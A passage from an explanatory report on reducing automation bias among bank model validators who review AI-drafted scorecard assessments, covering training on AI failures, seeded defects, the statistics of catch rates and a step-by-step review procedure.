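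The pilots are probably the better guide to validators, who already sign their reports and may have to explain them to auditors. Another declaration of responsibility is unlikely to change much. A bank could do more by reviewing what it rewards. Late reports are easier to notice than missed defects, so a validator can easily become accountable for speed. Validators are in effect accountable for agreement if rejecting a model takes much more work than signing an approval, such as several meetings with the lending department.

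To make validators accountable for accuracy, the bank needs some files in which it knows the right answer.

### Written reasons for agreeing

Most procedures require validators to give reasons only when they depart from the recommendation. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when rejecting one took extra work. If validators also had to give written reasons for agreeing, agreeing would save them less work. No trial appears to have tested this on validators, so the case for it is an inference.

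How validators are asked to check AI recommendations matters. In Skitka's experiment, telling some students in training that they must verify every automated instruction did not reduce errors, and neither did showing some the word "Verify" beside each one. A checkbox labelled "I have reviewed the AI's findings" would probably work no better.

*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz's interview with Nemeth, describes a more demanding exercise at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After choosing a stock, staff spend several days writing about why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. The interview gives no results, and several days is a lot to ask for every model.

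For the scorecard, one page might be enough. The validator could name the evidence they examined that the AI did not cite, give the strongest reason for rejecting the scorecard, and explain why that reason was not sufficient. "I recalculated defaults in each segment, and the largest gap was two defaults" would meet this standard, but "I agree that calibration is acceptable" would not. A language model could write such a page in seconds, so the approver should also ask the validator about it in person.

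### Practice with the AI's failures

Warnings about automation bias have a limited effect. In Skitka's experiment, participants who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training and 3.31 for those trained that they must verify the instructions. But when the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it just as often as the other groups did. That error is closer to a validator overlooking a defect that the AI left out.

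People seem more likely to notice faults that an automated aid misses if they have experienced its failures than if they have only heard about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two faults during training. When the aid later missed a fault, 18 percent of the students with that experience also overlooked the fault, compared with 80 percent of the others. At the next missed fault, the figures were 18 and 22 percent, presumably because the second group had learned from the first miss. The results come from only 23 people.

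The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid did not report. A validator who has practised on AI drafts containing false statements may therefore still overlook what a draft omits.

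Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, used the same simulation with 88 students. Of those who had not seen the aid fail before, 20.4 percent followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 percent of those who had seen it fail earlier in the session. Whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times beforehand made no clear difference.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, although five of them had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Most of those five could not properly report what they had looked at. A bank might log which pages of a model file a validator opens to identify anyone who opened none, but the log could not show that a validator had taken in the table of defaults.

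These results fit the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate. Training can also overcorrect. In the experiment in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants practised looking for flaws in an AI's advice and explanations. Those who saw its weaknesses early underestimated the AI and relied on it less. Validators trained only on bad drafts might start to dismiss correct warnings.

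A bank could prepare a set of scorecard files in which one AI draft fails to mention that the district breakdown is missing, another repeats the false calibration note, a third reports a harmless difference as a defect, and several are sound. Validators would see the correct answers after each file. The bank would need to revise the set when the vendor updates the AI, because the new version may fail in other ways.

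### Seeded defects

A seeded defect is a known fault placed in review material to test whether reviewers find it. Airports have long used this method. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. Screeners press a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, they inspect the bag again with the item removed from the image.

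In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted-image tests of 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted images can measure how well screeners detect real threats, although screeners at another airport had found about a third of the images unrealistic.

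The projected images may also improve detection by making targets less rare and giving screeners feedback. Seeded defects could do the same for validators, and a bank could tie validators' pay to how well they find them, as Yin and colleagues propose.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting mistakes in AI advice. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They have not tested the idea, but they warn that staff may become anxious, trust the AI too little afterwards, or switch to AI tools that the organization does not monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people after each drill and starting with a simple warning for those who fail.

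In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies building advanced AI similarly measure the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that staff override. They note that nobody has published such a test of the people who review AI agents' work at these companies. They also warn that the results probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

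To test whether validators catch defects that the AI misses, a bank could plant a defect in the model file or delete a correct finding from the AI's draft. Deleting a finding is easier, but it tests validators only on defects the AI can find. If validators and the AI struggle with the same defects, validators will do better on this test than on defects the AI really misses. A better method is to plant many defects in trial files, run the AI on them, and test validators on the ones it misses.

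Some test files should contain no defect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise a validator could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Harmless differences, like those Ahmadi Achachlouei uses as decoys, serve the same purpose.

### How many seeded defects a bank needs

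Suppose a validation team finds every defect the bank plants. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the team misses a share m of such defects, the chance that it finds all n of them is (1 − m)^n, assuming that the tests are independent. Ahmadi Achachlouei applies the usual 95 percent standard to tests of AI agents by finding the m at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

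| Seeded defects, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A bank with 40 models that planted one defect in every file each year would need more than seven years to reach 299 planted defects, and by then its validators and AI would have changed. Planting several defects in one file would not speed this up much, because a validator who skims that file may miss them all. Ahmadi Achachlouei treats variants of one case as a cluster for a similar reason.

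If a team finds 29 of 30 seeded defects, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. A more realistic team might find 21 of 30, or 70 percent, and its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 85 percent. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 50 percent after introducing an AI, a bank would need about 90 seeded defects before the change and 90 after it.

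Individual validators are even harder to judge. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 tests for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. When a score has consequences for someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 about 390. A validator who met one seeded defect a month would need more than eight years to complete even 100 tests. A bank should therefore use the results to judge its procedure, and respond to a single miss by talking with the validator.

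Banks could get a larger sample by pooling their tests. Ten banks with 30 seeded defects each would have 300, enough to put the average miss rate below 1 percent if nobody missed any. But the average could hide a weak bank. If nine banks found everything and the tenth missed nine of its 30 defects, the pooled miss rate would be only 3 percent. The files would also have to differ, since 300 reviews of the same 30 defects would provide little information about other kinds. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends combining data and using a large library of items representative of what screeners have to detect.

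Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. A trade association or supervisor could test validators in the same way by sending banks synthetic scorecard files, so that no bank had to share a real model. People who had no part in building the AI or training the validators should write the files, and would have to replace them as the answers leaked.

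### One procedure for the scorecard

The following procedure combines the best-supported measures. It is meant for validators who have already practised on good and bad AI drafts. Such practice reduced errors in the experiments with students.

| Step | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seed | In some files, a person outside the validation team plants a defect that the AI missed in trials and keeps a sealed record of it | Airport data support the measure; its use on validators is inference |
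| 2. Test | Scripts run the 40 inputs and compare defaults with predictions in every segment | Shown to find planted faults in a synthetic scorecard |
| 3. Commit | The validator reads the file and locks a list of concerns with provisional severities | Experiments, with mixed results among experts |
| 4. Compare | The validator sees the AI's findings, then its recommendation, and explains each concern they drop | Inference from experiments on anchoring |
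| 5. Give reasons | The validator writes a page defending the decision, including a decision to agree | Inference |
| 6. Second validation | For the most consequential models and a random few, another validator works without AI | Experiments support sincere dissent in groups; blind validation is inference |
| 7. Reveal | The bank discloses any seeded defect, restores the file and repeats the affected checks | Airport practice; inference for banks |
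| 8. Decide | The approver questions the validators, especially where they disagree, and decides | Inference |
| 9. Follow up | The bank records defects that emerge later | Inference |

Suppose the bank has removed a year of bad loans from the scorecard's development data and from the note that explains them, and the AI's draft does not mention the gap. If the validator lists the gap at step 3, the bank has a clear case of independent challenge. If the validator then drops it after reading the recommendation, the record shows the AI's influence. If a second validator who has not seen the draft finds the gap in the same altered file, the bank learns that the defect could be found without the draft.

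The altered file must never lead to a real approval. Whoever holds the sealed record should therefore be able to block the scorecard's release, and should disclose the defect as soon as the validator reports it or submits the review. Internal auditors could hold the record, since they already check whether the bank's model risk practices work.

A small bank that cannot afford every step should probably drop the second validation first, because it costs the most and has not been tested directly. Practice files and a locked list of concerns are cheaper and have some experimental support. The bank should also stop judging validators on turnaround time alone, because that gives them a reason to lock a short list to finish sooner.

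Seeded defects cover only faults that someone thought to plant, so the bank also needs to learn from defects it discovers after approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI in research record how far AI assisted the human review, what each defect was, how severe it was, and whether it was found during review, before use or afterwards. The bank could keep a similar record. If defaults exceed the scorecard's predictions a year later, it could check the locked list, the AI's draft and the validator's page of reasons to see whether anyone had raised the problem, and at which step it was lost.
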